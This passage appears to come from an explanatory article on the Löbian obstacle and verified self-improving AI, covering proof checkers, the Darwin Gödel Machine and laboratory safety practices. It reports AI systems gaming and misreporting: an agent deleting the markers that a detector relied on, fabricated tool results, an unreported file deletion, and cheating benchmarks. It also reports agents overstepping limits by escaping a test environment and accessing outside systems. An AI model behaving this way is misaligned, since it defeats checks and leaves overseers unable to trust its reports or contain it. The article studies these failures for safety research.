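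The follow-up also has to assume something about how the agent's choices relate to each other. Suppose morning action A is worth 0.9 if the agent later responds in one way and 0.2 if it responds in another, while action B is worth 0.8 and 0.1. A is better by 0.1 in both cases. But if the agent takes choosing A as a sign that it will make the worse response later, and choosing B as a sign that it will make the better one, A looks worth 0.2 and B looks worth 0.8, so it chooses B. One way to exclude this is to assume that the agent can infer nothing about its later choice from its current one. Other approaches are to settle for a weaker kind of optimality or to require the agent to explore, so that it finds out what each option is worth. Exploration is reasonable for a program that plays games but harder to recommend for changes that can't be undone.

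### One inductor for people and one for machines

Demski's research programme for 2026 moves from an agent's trust in itself to its trust in another agent. *Abram Demski*, a project description from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, proposes a model with two logical inductors. One represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and the other represents the progress of AI. The aim is to work out when one should trust the other. The agents in this model act on their latest beliefs, so the project sets aside the problem of staying loyal to an early prior.

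The self-trust theorem relates an inductor's prices to its own later prices, so it doesn't answer this question. Two inductors that work from the same axioms will eventually agree about everything those axioms can prove or disprove, but they can disagree forever about statements the axioms leave open without either losing money.

But the market picture does suggest how trust between them could develop. If people can see the AI's prices, some traders on the human side will copy them. When a question is settled and the AI was right, those traders make money and gain more influence over the human prices. People would come to follow the AI on whether bridges will hold, for example, without understanding its engineering. This works only for questions that are eventually settled, and only if the AI's past record is a fair guide to its next answer. An AI that gave honest prices only until the stakes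 were high enough would have a perfect record up to that point. Some philosophical questions, such as which outcomes people should want an AI to bring about, may also never be settled, so no trader would be paid for being right about them.

If the research goes well, Demski expects it to produce advice for engineers who build systems such as large language models. MATS also lists a more speculative project in which he tries to guess that advice now, so that people can start testing it on existing systems.

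## Can a fixed checker audit the changes instead?

The approaches so far try to give an agent its own reasons for trusting its successors. Designers can instead have every change checked by a part of the system that the agent cannot modify. A proof checker can be a few hundred lines long, and it can stay the same while the rest of the system changes. But the system can never improve the checker or the theory behind it.

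### Trust that comes from outside

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, describe an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Its replacement mechanism makes two demands:

- a proof that the new version will leave the file alone until the next replacement
- a direct comparison of code, to confirm that the new version has the same replacement mechanism, including the same proof checker, or has none

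People can then reason as follows. Version 1 leaves the file alone. It installs version 2 only after its checker has accepted a proof that version 2 will do the same. The checker accepts only proofs of true statements, so version 2 is safe until it installs version 3. Version 2 has the same checker, so the argument repeats for every later version.

The third sentence of that argument assumes that the checker's theory is sound. The operating system doesn't need this assumption, because it only runs the checker and acts on the result. The people who do assume it can justify it from outside the theory, either by studying the axioms and finding them obviously true or by proving the theory's soundness in a stronger theory. Löb's theorem limits only what a theory can prove about itself. Because neither the theory nor the checker changes, people have to establish their soundness only once.

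In the original problem, A1 had to prove in its own theory that anything A0 proved in the same theory would be true. Version 1 of the operating system proves no such thing, and it doesn't evaluate version 3 at all.

The example is easy in one respect because an operating system runs ordinary code, and we can prove from that code that no instruction touches the file. If the new version were instead an agent that chose its actions by searching for proofs, the old version would need the soundness schema again to show in advance that those actions would be safe.

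### Separate rules for inner and outer actions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a way around this in their 2013 paper. The agent follows one rule when it acts on the world and another when it changes itself:

- **Outer actions.** The agent may act on the world only after proving that the result will be the goal or the harmless default.
- **Inner actions.** The agent may install a new program if it can prove that the program follows these same two rules, using the same theory.

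A1's earlier argument failed at the step from "A0 has proved that action b is safe" to "action b is safe". Under the split rule, A1 doesn't need this step. It only needs to show that A0 never acts without a proof, which it can confirm by reading A0's code. A0 can install its own successor in the same way, and so on forever, without using up any layers of trust. An outsider who believes the theory is sound can conclude that every outer action of every successor will be safe.

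The successors can search faster, use more memory or find proofs by new methods, but they can't adopt new axioms, however good the reasons. This restriction is mild if the theory is ZFC, which covers nearly all the mathematics engineers use.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff objected that the split rule breaks the naturalistic principle, under which an agent judges changes to itself as it judges any other action. An agent could leave its own code unchanged and build an unrestricted agent in the outside world, where the inner rule doesn't apply.

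How much this matters depends on the outer rule. If every outer action needs a full proof of safety, then so does building the second agent, and A1 will usually be unable to supply one. The split rule is then inconsistent, but on the side of caution, since A1 may turn itself into A0 but may not build a separate, identical A0. The danger arises when designers relax the outer rule, as they would have to for a real AI, because hardly anything about the outside world can be proved. For example, a railway scheduler allowed to take any outer action that it expects to reduce delays could rent computers and start a new program on them, and the strict rule about its own code would not prevent this.

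A fixed checker therefore has to control what the system can do as well as how it changes. For example, the designers could run the wire from the computer to the railway signals through the checker, but they would still have to find every other wire out of the computer.

### Successors that only think, and AIs with no successors

Weaver suggested a stricter limit, under which the assistant may prove theorems but never act. This works well where proofs are hard to find but easy to check. It works less well when decisions must be made quickly, because each one has to wait for the older, slower agent.

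A more drastic option is to build an AI that does not rewrite itself at all. In an entry for Arbital, Yudkowsky described a "known-algorithm non-self-improving" AI. People would understand the algorithms that make it intelligent, and it would get its power from something like a very large cluster of computers. It would not need to approve a successor of its own design, so the Löbian obstacle would arise only if it built other agents as part of its work.

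Today's neural networks fit only half of this description. Engineers write the training algorithm, and it usually stays fixed while the network learns. But training produces the algorithm that the finished network runs, and engineers only partly understand that algorithm. They can't rule out that it includes a process that searches for plans, with aims of its own and an interest in becoming more capable. A fixed training algorithm is a much weaker safeguard than a fixed checker, because it determines how the network changes without testing whether any particular change is acceptable.

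### A prover that replaces its own checker

Software that changes itself under the control of a proof checker already exists. Milawa is a theorem prover, a program that helps people find proofs and checks them. It starts with a small, simple checker and replaces it with more powerful ones, up to what its developers call level 11. The later checkers accept much larger proof steps, so the proofs are shorter.

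Its home page, from Kookamara, describes a chain of trust in which people trust checker A, use A to verify B, then use B to verify C, and so on. Each new checker must come with a proof that it accepts only formulas that A would also accept.

Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because what A has to prove is "if B accepts φ, then A can prove φ". Both halves of this claim are about provability, and A never has to conclude that φ is true. Once A has proved the claim, a rule built into Milawa allows B to take over. Any argument that this rule is safe has to come from outside Milawa.

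In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) used a different theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line core follows that logic, and that the software that runs the core does so correctly. Together, these results imply that Milawa will never prove a false statement, no matter how anyone uses its ability to replace its own checker.

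This still leaves some things to trust. The software underneath Milawa has 8,200 lines of verified machine code, but also 200 lines of unverified C that set aside memory at the start. HOL4 could have a flaw, the mathematical description of the processor could be wrong, or the physical processor could fail. Nobody has to trust Milawa's user interface, which lets people skip proofs and add any axioms they like, because the verified core checks the complete proof when they have finished.

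Myreen and other researchers have since done the same for a second prover. *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, from the CakeML project, describes a verified copy of HOL Light, a well-known prover, with a proof down to the machine code that every theorem it exports is valid. Candle relies on a verified compiler, also called CakeML, to translate programs into machine code. According to the project, the compiler's latest version works through eight intermediate languages and can produce code for six types of processor.

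The CakeML researchers also ran the compiler on its own source code inside HOL4, which produced a machine-code compiler and a proof that it is correct. This closes a gap that Ken Thompson pointed out in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler with a hidden flaw can insert the same flaw whenever it compiles a new version of itself, and an auditor who read only the new version's source code would find nothing wrong.

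These systems are good evidence that a program can go through many audited changes without losing a property. But they are unusually favourable cases, because "accepts only what A accepts" is an exact statement about two programs, and a checker that satisfies it does everything people wanted from it.

### What it costs to let the checker change

Milawa's successors can never prove anything that the original could not. To let successors prove more, Kumar, a computer scientist then at Cambridge, and Fallenstein suggested replacing Milawa's test with one that checks whether everything the new checker accepts is true. A new checker could then use a stronger theory, but the system would need a way to infer that a provable statement is true.

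Fallenstein and Kumar built part of what this requires in HOL4. HOL stands for higher-order logic, in which statements can refer to functions and sets as well as individual objects. Kumar and others had already defined a copy of HOL inside HOL4 and proved that anything provable in the copy is true under every interpretation that satisfies its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar added a program that constructs one particular interpretation, in which the copy's symbols mean the same as HOL4's own. If there is a proof in the copy that a file is safe, the claim is true under this interpretation, so the file is safe.

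The program can produce a theorem of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" for nearly any φ, including false ones. By Gödel's theorem, HOL can't prove such theorems about itself without an added assumption, which here is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is the same kind of very large set that guaranteed the consistency of the layers above ZFC.

But the inner proofs cannot use this assumption. If they assume one inaccessible cardinal, the outer system has to assume two, and so on, which is the old countdown in a new form. To avoid it, Fallenstein and Kumar used a relative of Fallenstein's method with the unknown number κ. Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v, and any updates it permits, will behave safely for t updates. The replacement mechanism installs v only after a proof of this statement:

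For every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

The reflection program turns the existence of such a proof into a slightly weaker conclusion:

For every t, if there are t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

If v is safe for t updates, the present system, which is about to install v, is safe for t + 1, because installing v is itself an update. The extra cardinal in the assumption therefore matches the extra update in the conclusion, and the present system satisfies the first statement. Its successors can use the same argument.

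People still have to assume that, for every t, there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger set whose existence set theorists often assume. So even a checker that can change requires trust from outside, and more of it than a fixed checker does.

The reflection program worked, but Fallenstein and Kumar left the self-modifying system itself to future work. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that they ran into difficulties that the earlier theory had not made obvious. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which allows a single statement to cover many types of object. One of those types stands for the universe of sets in which the inner copy gets its meaning, and the program cannot handle statements that mention that type.

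The next step was to build toy agents that reason in this way, and a $36,750 grant paid for the work. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* explains that the existing solutions were pen-and-paper proofs, which the available software did not support well. Kumar and his team chose Botworld, a simple simulated world of robots, as the setting. Kumar had moved to DeepMind by the time Creighton (2019) interviewed him for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, four years after the original paper. He said that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had turned out to be a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and better understood what a prototype agent would require, but had not produced one.

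### Amin's tower of gates

Amin returned to the problem in 2026 from programming language research. Researchers had largely given up on languages that let programs rewrite their own rules, because proving anything about them was so hard. In one such setting, Mitchell Wand showed in 1998 that two programs are interchangeable only if they are identical apart from the names of their variables. Even replacing (+ 1 2) with 3 is unsafe if the surrounding program can inspect the code.

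Amin's system is a tower of interpreters. The user's program is at level 0, an interpreter at level 1 runs it, an interpreter at level 2 runs level 1, and so on. The gate at each boundary has a policy that specifies what must be proved about a proposed change. The change that lets (2 3 4) mean multiplication would overwrite a rule at level 1, so when a program at level 0 proposes it, the proposal has to pass the gate between those levels. Lean's core, or kernel, checks the attached proof. A proposal without a valid proof, such as the doubling rule, never reaches the running program.

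Accepted changes can be chained safely. If one change preserves all the original results, and the next preserves all the results of the changed system, then the two together preserve the original results. After a million changes, (+ 1 2) still gives 3. All the changes share one risk, a flaw in the kernel or the policy, so making more of them doesn't add new risks.

The policies can also change. The policy for the lowest gate is stored at level 1, so a program can alter it only by passing the gate between levels 1 and 2. That gate has its own policy, stored at level 2, which a program can alter only through the gate above, and so on up the tower. Because the Lean kernel is outside the tower, a new policy can change what must be proved for a proposal to pass, but it can't change what counts as a proof.

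This arrangement is only as strict as the policies that control other policies. Suppose someone proposes that the lowest gate accept everything. The kernel does not itself forbid this, so the gate above must have a policy that does. That policy could require any new policy to accept only changes that the old one would have accepted. This is Milawa's test again, and it never lets the rules become more permissive, even when they should. Testing whether the newly permitted changes are good would require a definition of "good", and if that definition relied on the truth of later proofs, the test would also need the soundness schema. Designers could also fix the policy at some level and allow no changes above it. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate can't work at all.

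### Seventeen million lines

Muehlhauser objected in 2013 that formal verification takes too many hours of human work. This was a real limit on any design of this kind, because a checker that requires proofs is useless if nobody can supply them. Amin's case for trying again relies partly on large language models, which can now propose a change and write the accompanying proof.

The best evidence of how far this has gone comes from pure mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (the newsletter Understanding AI, November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified its 17 million lines of Lean as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A 76,000-line version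 appeared five days after the release, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

The checker made it possible to verify 17 million lines of proof, far too many for anyone to referee by reading, without deciding whether Claude was trustworthy. This is how a fixed checker is supposed to work with a much more capable system, and it worked on a problem that had been open since 1859. Proofs about software have many more cases and fewer deep ideas, but it would now be odd to reject proof-checked self-modification on the grounds that the proofs are too hard to find.

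The Riemann hypothesis was also easier to specify than most requirements for AI systems. Its statement takes a few lines of Lean, which mathematicians can read and agree are correct. If those lines had contained a mistake, the other 17 million would have proved a different statement.

### Goals that the property doesn't mention

A proof guarantees only the stated property. Suppose every new version of the railway scheduler must come with a proof that it will never send a train over a closed bridge. A successor could meet this requirement and also have a new aim, such as acquiring as many computers as possible. It would keep trains off closed bridges while spending the repair budget on hardware. Its proof would be valid, so the checker would accept the change.

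The designers could add a rule about the budget, but the successor could pursue its new aim in some other way. They could instead require that the successor have the old goals and no others. This is possible in the formal models, because the goal is a formula in the agent's code. In a neural network, nobody knows whether any part encodes the goals, or how to find it if one does. The designers could also require that the successor behave exactly as its predecessor would have, but this would exclude every improvement in behaviour along with any new goals.

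The split rule has the same weakness. It forbids A0 to act without a proof that the result will be the goal or the default, but if several actions pass this test, A0 may choose among them for any reason.

Kumar (2017), in slides on formal methods and AI, called proofs for AI premature because the specifications were still unclear. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, but specifications can still be unclear. Researchers can verify some neural networks when the requirement is easy to state. Katz and colleagues did so in *Reluplex* (2017) for an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Its networks had about 300 neurons each, and their inputs were quantities such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft. The researchers could therefore state what a network must advise when those quantities fall within certain ranges.

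No one has a formula that picks out which of a large language model's answers would deceive a reader or help someone build a weapon. Without such a formula, no one can formally state that the model is safe, so the checker has no such claim to check. People can still state narrower properties of the software around the model, for example that it can't send a message without a person's approval.

### Guaranteed safe AI

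The most ambitious plan to fill this gap is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They propose that an AI system should come with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable
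- a verifier, which produces a proof or some other checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model

For the railway, the world model would describe how trains, weather and wear affect a bridge. The specification might require the yearly chance of a collapse to stay below one in a million. An untrusted AI could then design a timetable and prove that it meets this limit. The proof would be about the timetable, which is much simpler than the AI, so engineers could retrain the AI as often as they liked without auditing its internal workings again. The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple and based on similar ideas.

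Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an online post from August 2024. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as its model of the world is accurate. Dickson argued that no sufficiently exact model exists, or is likely to exist soon, for the dangers people worry about most, such as an AI that helps to create a new disease. A useful model would have to describe how an unfamiliar molecule affects the human body, and someone would have to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to use it.

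The proposal's defenders can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can include uncertainty, so that the proof puts an upper limit on the probability of harm across many ways the world might be. This is a good answer for bridges, where engineers have long used safety margins to cover what they don't know. It is weaker for new diseases, because a model that included all the uncertainty might not rule out harm from any action except doing nothing.

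Recent progress has improved the verifier more than the world model or the specification. An AI that can write millions of lines of correct proof can presumably also help write world models and specifications, but no checker can determine whether those are right. People have to compare the world model's predictions with measurements, and read the specification to decide whether it describes what they want. An AI with aims of its own might have drafted that specification.

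## How are self-improving systems checked in practice?

Today's AI systems that rewrite parts of themselves mostly do so without proofs. Their builders test each new version on a set of tasks and keep it if it does well enough. One of these systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is partly named after the Gödel machine, a much older design that would change its own code only after proving that the change would help.

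### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber introduced the older design in a 2003 technical report, *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The search uses axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's entire initial code and a utility function chosen by the designers. Schmidhuber's later history of AI, *2006* (2007), describes the searcher as producing pairs, each containing a proof and a program. When a proof shows that using the paired program to rewrite the machine will increase utility, the machine carries out the rewrite. A rewrite can change any part of the code and may even destroy the proof searcher.

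What the machine has to prove is roughly this inequality:

expected utility of switching to the new program now > expected utility of keeping the present code and searching on

The right-hand side includes any better rewrite that the machine might find later, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. This is why Schmidhuber calls every such rewrite globally optimal. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he adds that if there is no provably useful rewrite, humans will not find one either. That is true only of humans who accept the same axioms and insist on proof, since an engineer can also try a change and observe the results.

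Fallenstein and Soares found a problem on each side of the inequality. On the left, the new program will usually rewrite itself later, relying on proofs in the same theory. To prove that switching is worth much, the machine has to prove that those later rewrites will be good. This requires the soundness schema, so a Gödel machine can't prove it for a successor that uses the machine's own theory.

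The machine has to rule out that its unchanged self would do better. Suppose a railway scheduler considers a rewrite that doubles the speed of its proof search. Although this looks like an obvious improvement, the slower version might find a different proof first and install a different program, which might turn out to be excellent. The machine can't rule this out without running the slower search to see what it would find.

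Fallenstein and Soares's agents avoid the second problem because they compare each proposal with a simple fallback, such as doing nothing, rather than with their own continued search. A Gödel machine can still accept a rewrite when the results of switching and of continuing to search are both easy to work out, though these are not the cases that made people interested in self-improvement. For example, a deadline might leave no time for further searching, and the new program might finish the task without ever rewriting itself.

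### A score instead of a proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, raised the more practical objection that most changes to a real AI system cannot be proved beneficial. For example, a new tool for running tests may help a programming assistant or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. So they kept the idea of a program that edits its own code, but tested the changes instead of requiring a proof.

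Their program is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and some ordinary Python code that gives the model instructions and tools. The language model never changes. The agent can rewrite only the code around it. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round then went as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
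2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at the test tasks, proposes a new feature, and adds the feature to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and may go on to a larger set of tasks. Otherwise the system discards it.

The tasks came from two standard collections, SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in Python software, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues chose programming because an agent has to program to edit its own code. They call it a key assumption that an agent that gets better at the tests should also get better at improving itself.

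After 80 rounds on each collection, the best agents did much better than the first one:

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

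The agents had learned to view a file a few lines at a time, to replace a single passage without rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a language model pick the best. Most of these changes are sensible and would help on other tasks too, and the last two rows show that some of the gain carried over. When Zhang and colleagues ran the first agent and the best agent with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best scored 59.5%.

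The two middle rows show that the score used to guide a search can overstate an agent's improvement. The best agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 16.5 on the whole of Polyglot. The agent that does best on a small sample is usually both good and lucky, and its changes may suit those tasks in particular.

The archive mattered because the best agent's line of ancestors on SWE-bench includes two agents that scored lower than their parents. A rule that each version must beat the last would have ended that line. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that always modified its latest agent, and one bad change made later improvements harder. With an archive, a bad change wastes only the time spent on it, because the older agents are still available.

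The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise in the Darwin Gödel Machine because the system records only how many tasks a new agent solved and never has to establish that the agent's later decisions will be correct. The agents also can't alter the program that keeps the archive, chooses parents and runs the tests. This program resembles the fixed proof checker in other designs, but it uses test scores instead of proofs.

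### The missing markers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model in these agents, sometimes hallucinated tool use when its input was very long. In one log, it wrote a command and a report that six tests had passed, though it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this problem.

To make imitated tool use detectable, an agent's code inserted special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text that the model had written itself, the model was imitating tool use. An agent could earn up to 1 point on a task for inventing nothing, and up to 2 if it also used real tools every time. Its final score was the average over three tasks.

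The run lasted 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67, after its ancestors had tried measures such as deleting reports of tool use when no tool had run. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, although its instructions told it to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the detector found nothing wrong.

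Zhang and colleagues hid the detector from the agents because cheating was more common when the agents could read it. But the detector relied on markers produced by the agents' own code. A comment beside the edit reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine tidying. The model may or may not have been considering the score when it made this change, but the system would have rewarded the edit either way.

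The archive keeps every change to the code, and the researchers caught the problem by reading the one that led to the perfect score. Reading the changes is a reasonable audit for an experiment of 150 rounds with a known fault to look for. It would be much harder to find the same edit among the billions of rewrites that Fallenstein imagined.

### Similar systems, and what their scores leave out

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes similar systems from other groups. Live-SWE-Agent improves its own tools while working on a task, and Gödel Agent, which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, changes its code as it runs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. This makes sense because an agent's own score on programming tasks may be a poor guide to the agents it will produce. This approach comes closest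 to the question behind tiling, but it can measure only descendants that already exist.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure, written by people, to propose and test changes. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and the newer Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. This lets them improve more of themselves, but leaves less that people can check once and then rely on.

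A programming score is also weak evidence of whether an agent still refuses dangerous requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that agents that improve through experience can become less safe as they accumulate memories of earlier tasks, and can introduce security flaws when they write tools and reuse them. Even agents built on top models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had these problems.

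Memory could do this if, for example, the railway scheduler stores notes on what has worked. Suppose it once skipped an inspection, the trains ran on time and nobody complained, so it recorded a success. After a few hundred notes like this, it may skip inspections routinely, even though its language model and code are the same as on its first day. Like the robot that rolls too close to a magnet, it has changed itself without taking any step that looks like self-modification. A check that runs only when the code changes would miss this change.

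The argument about a million small risks depends partly on whether such faults make later ones more likely, and there is some evidence that they can. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that rare cases of misalignment in fully self-improving AI could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood". This is a forecast. Nobody has yet measured the effect over a long series of models, each built by the one before, because no such series exists.

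### How much of its own development does AI lead?

Large companies have come part of the way towards a self-improving system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". In September, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

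凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each type, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each type on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, where "led" means that the AI does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of it reached full autonomy.

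Claude therefore rated its own contribution. Asking people instead isn't obviously better. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February that had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing.

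METR later examined Anthropic from the inside, between August and October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, mostly from helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

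Claude helps build its successor. People still decide whether to use that successor, but they see only a small part of the work that goes into it. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further review, and that about 50 of these reach a human reviewer.

### What a laboratory requires before it uses a new model

Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities. It does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development too. In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its rules after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal test of its hacking ability, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber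 Threshold* (2026).

The new approach uses safety cases, an idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation even to continue a major training run, which goes further than most earlier rules. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

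By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different protections at each stage: isolated computers during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse after release. OpenAI now also publishes tests of whether a new model could speed up AI development, in a separate section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

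Another party must also be able to repeat an audit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. This is much better than taking the developer's word, but it still differs from a computer-checked proof, which anyone can download and check without permission.

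### Models that cheat on the test

Agent 114 was an early example of a common problem. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. According to InternetUA, the rates for other current models range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Google made both Gemini models, yet their rates differ widely, so a good result for one model is not much evidence about another from the same company.

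*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The agent would have passed if the test had measured only free space.

Even the lower rates matter when AI does a lot of the work. If Claude cheated on 4.1% of 15,000 development tasks, that would be 615, and one of them might be writing a safety test for the next model. The real number could be much smaller, because testers choose scenarios where cheating is possible and tempting, and people at a laboratory review important results.

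Cheating can also make the tests themselves unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its tests of ability, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model may seem able to do a difficult task when it has only exploited a weakness in the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from AISI's hacking tests, including 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, based on 475 runs per model. Most models would not admit wrongdoing when asked, so asking them is a weak check. In July, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

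### Judging work that has no answer key

Someone who builds a safer successor also has to decide which research is worth doing, and no automatic test can score that choice. A laboratory could ask an AI to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well current models do this. They had AI write proposals for safety research, asked experienced researchers to score them, and gave models pairs of proposals to choose between. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed on 77%.

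Random guessing would score 50%, and each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even the best model may be only slightly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models at other work, scored close to chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

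The human figure also needs care, because it depends on which judgements are counted and whether they were made before or after discussion. Researchers' estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68% after discussion, for judgements they felt strongly confident about, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with clearly different scores. On closer decisions, which take up much of a research manager's time, experts may agree too little for anyone to tell whether an AI judge is right. One reader of the online announcement of *TASTE* thought the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

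AI judges can also be too lenient. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, recognised every sound research proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. When prompted to be more critical, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but recognised only 74.4% of the sound ones. A judge whose verdicts depend this much on the wording of its prompt is a weak basis for approving a successor.

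Some research decisions are easier to score because someone can look at what happened next. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. If that improvement continues, AI may become good at choosing the next experiment well before it becomes good at judging whether a line of safety research addresses the right danger.

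### When a test is better evidence, and when a proof is

Testing measures how the actual system behaves. When the Darwin Gödel Machine tried a new editing tool, the score reflected how the language model responded to it, including behavior that no one could have written down as axioms. No one had to define good programming either, because it was enough to collect problems and check the solutions. A proof that the tool never corrupts a file would have been useful, but it couldn't have shown that the model would use the tool well.

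A proof covers cases that nobody has tried, and it does not get weaker when someone searches for a way past it. Suppose a test wrongly passes 1% of harmful changes, independently of one another. If a system proposes 100 different harmful changes, the chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. A self-improving system makes many attempts and keeps whatever passes, so it will tend to find the weak points in its tests even if it isn't looking for them. By contrast, a false statement has no proof in a sound theory, however often the system tries.

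Proofs and tests can be used together. Zhang and colleagues could have required a proof that every tool use inserts its marker in the log, which is an exact claim about a few lines of Python. Agent 114's edit would have failed that requirement. They would still have needed tests to check whether the model had stopped inventing its results.

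## What have researchers concluded about the obstacle's importance?

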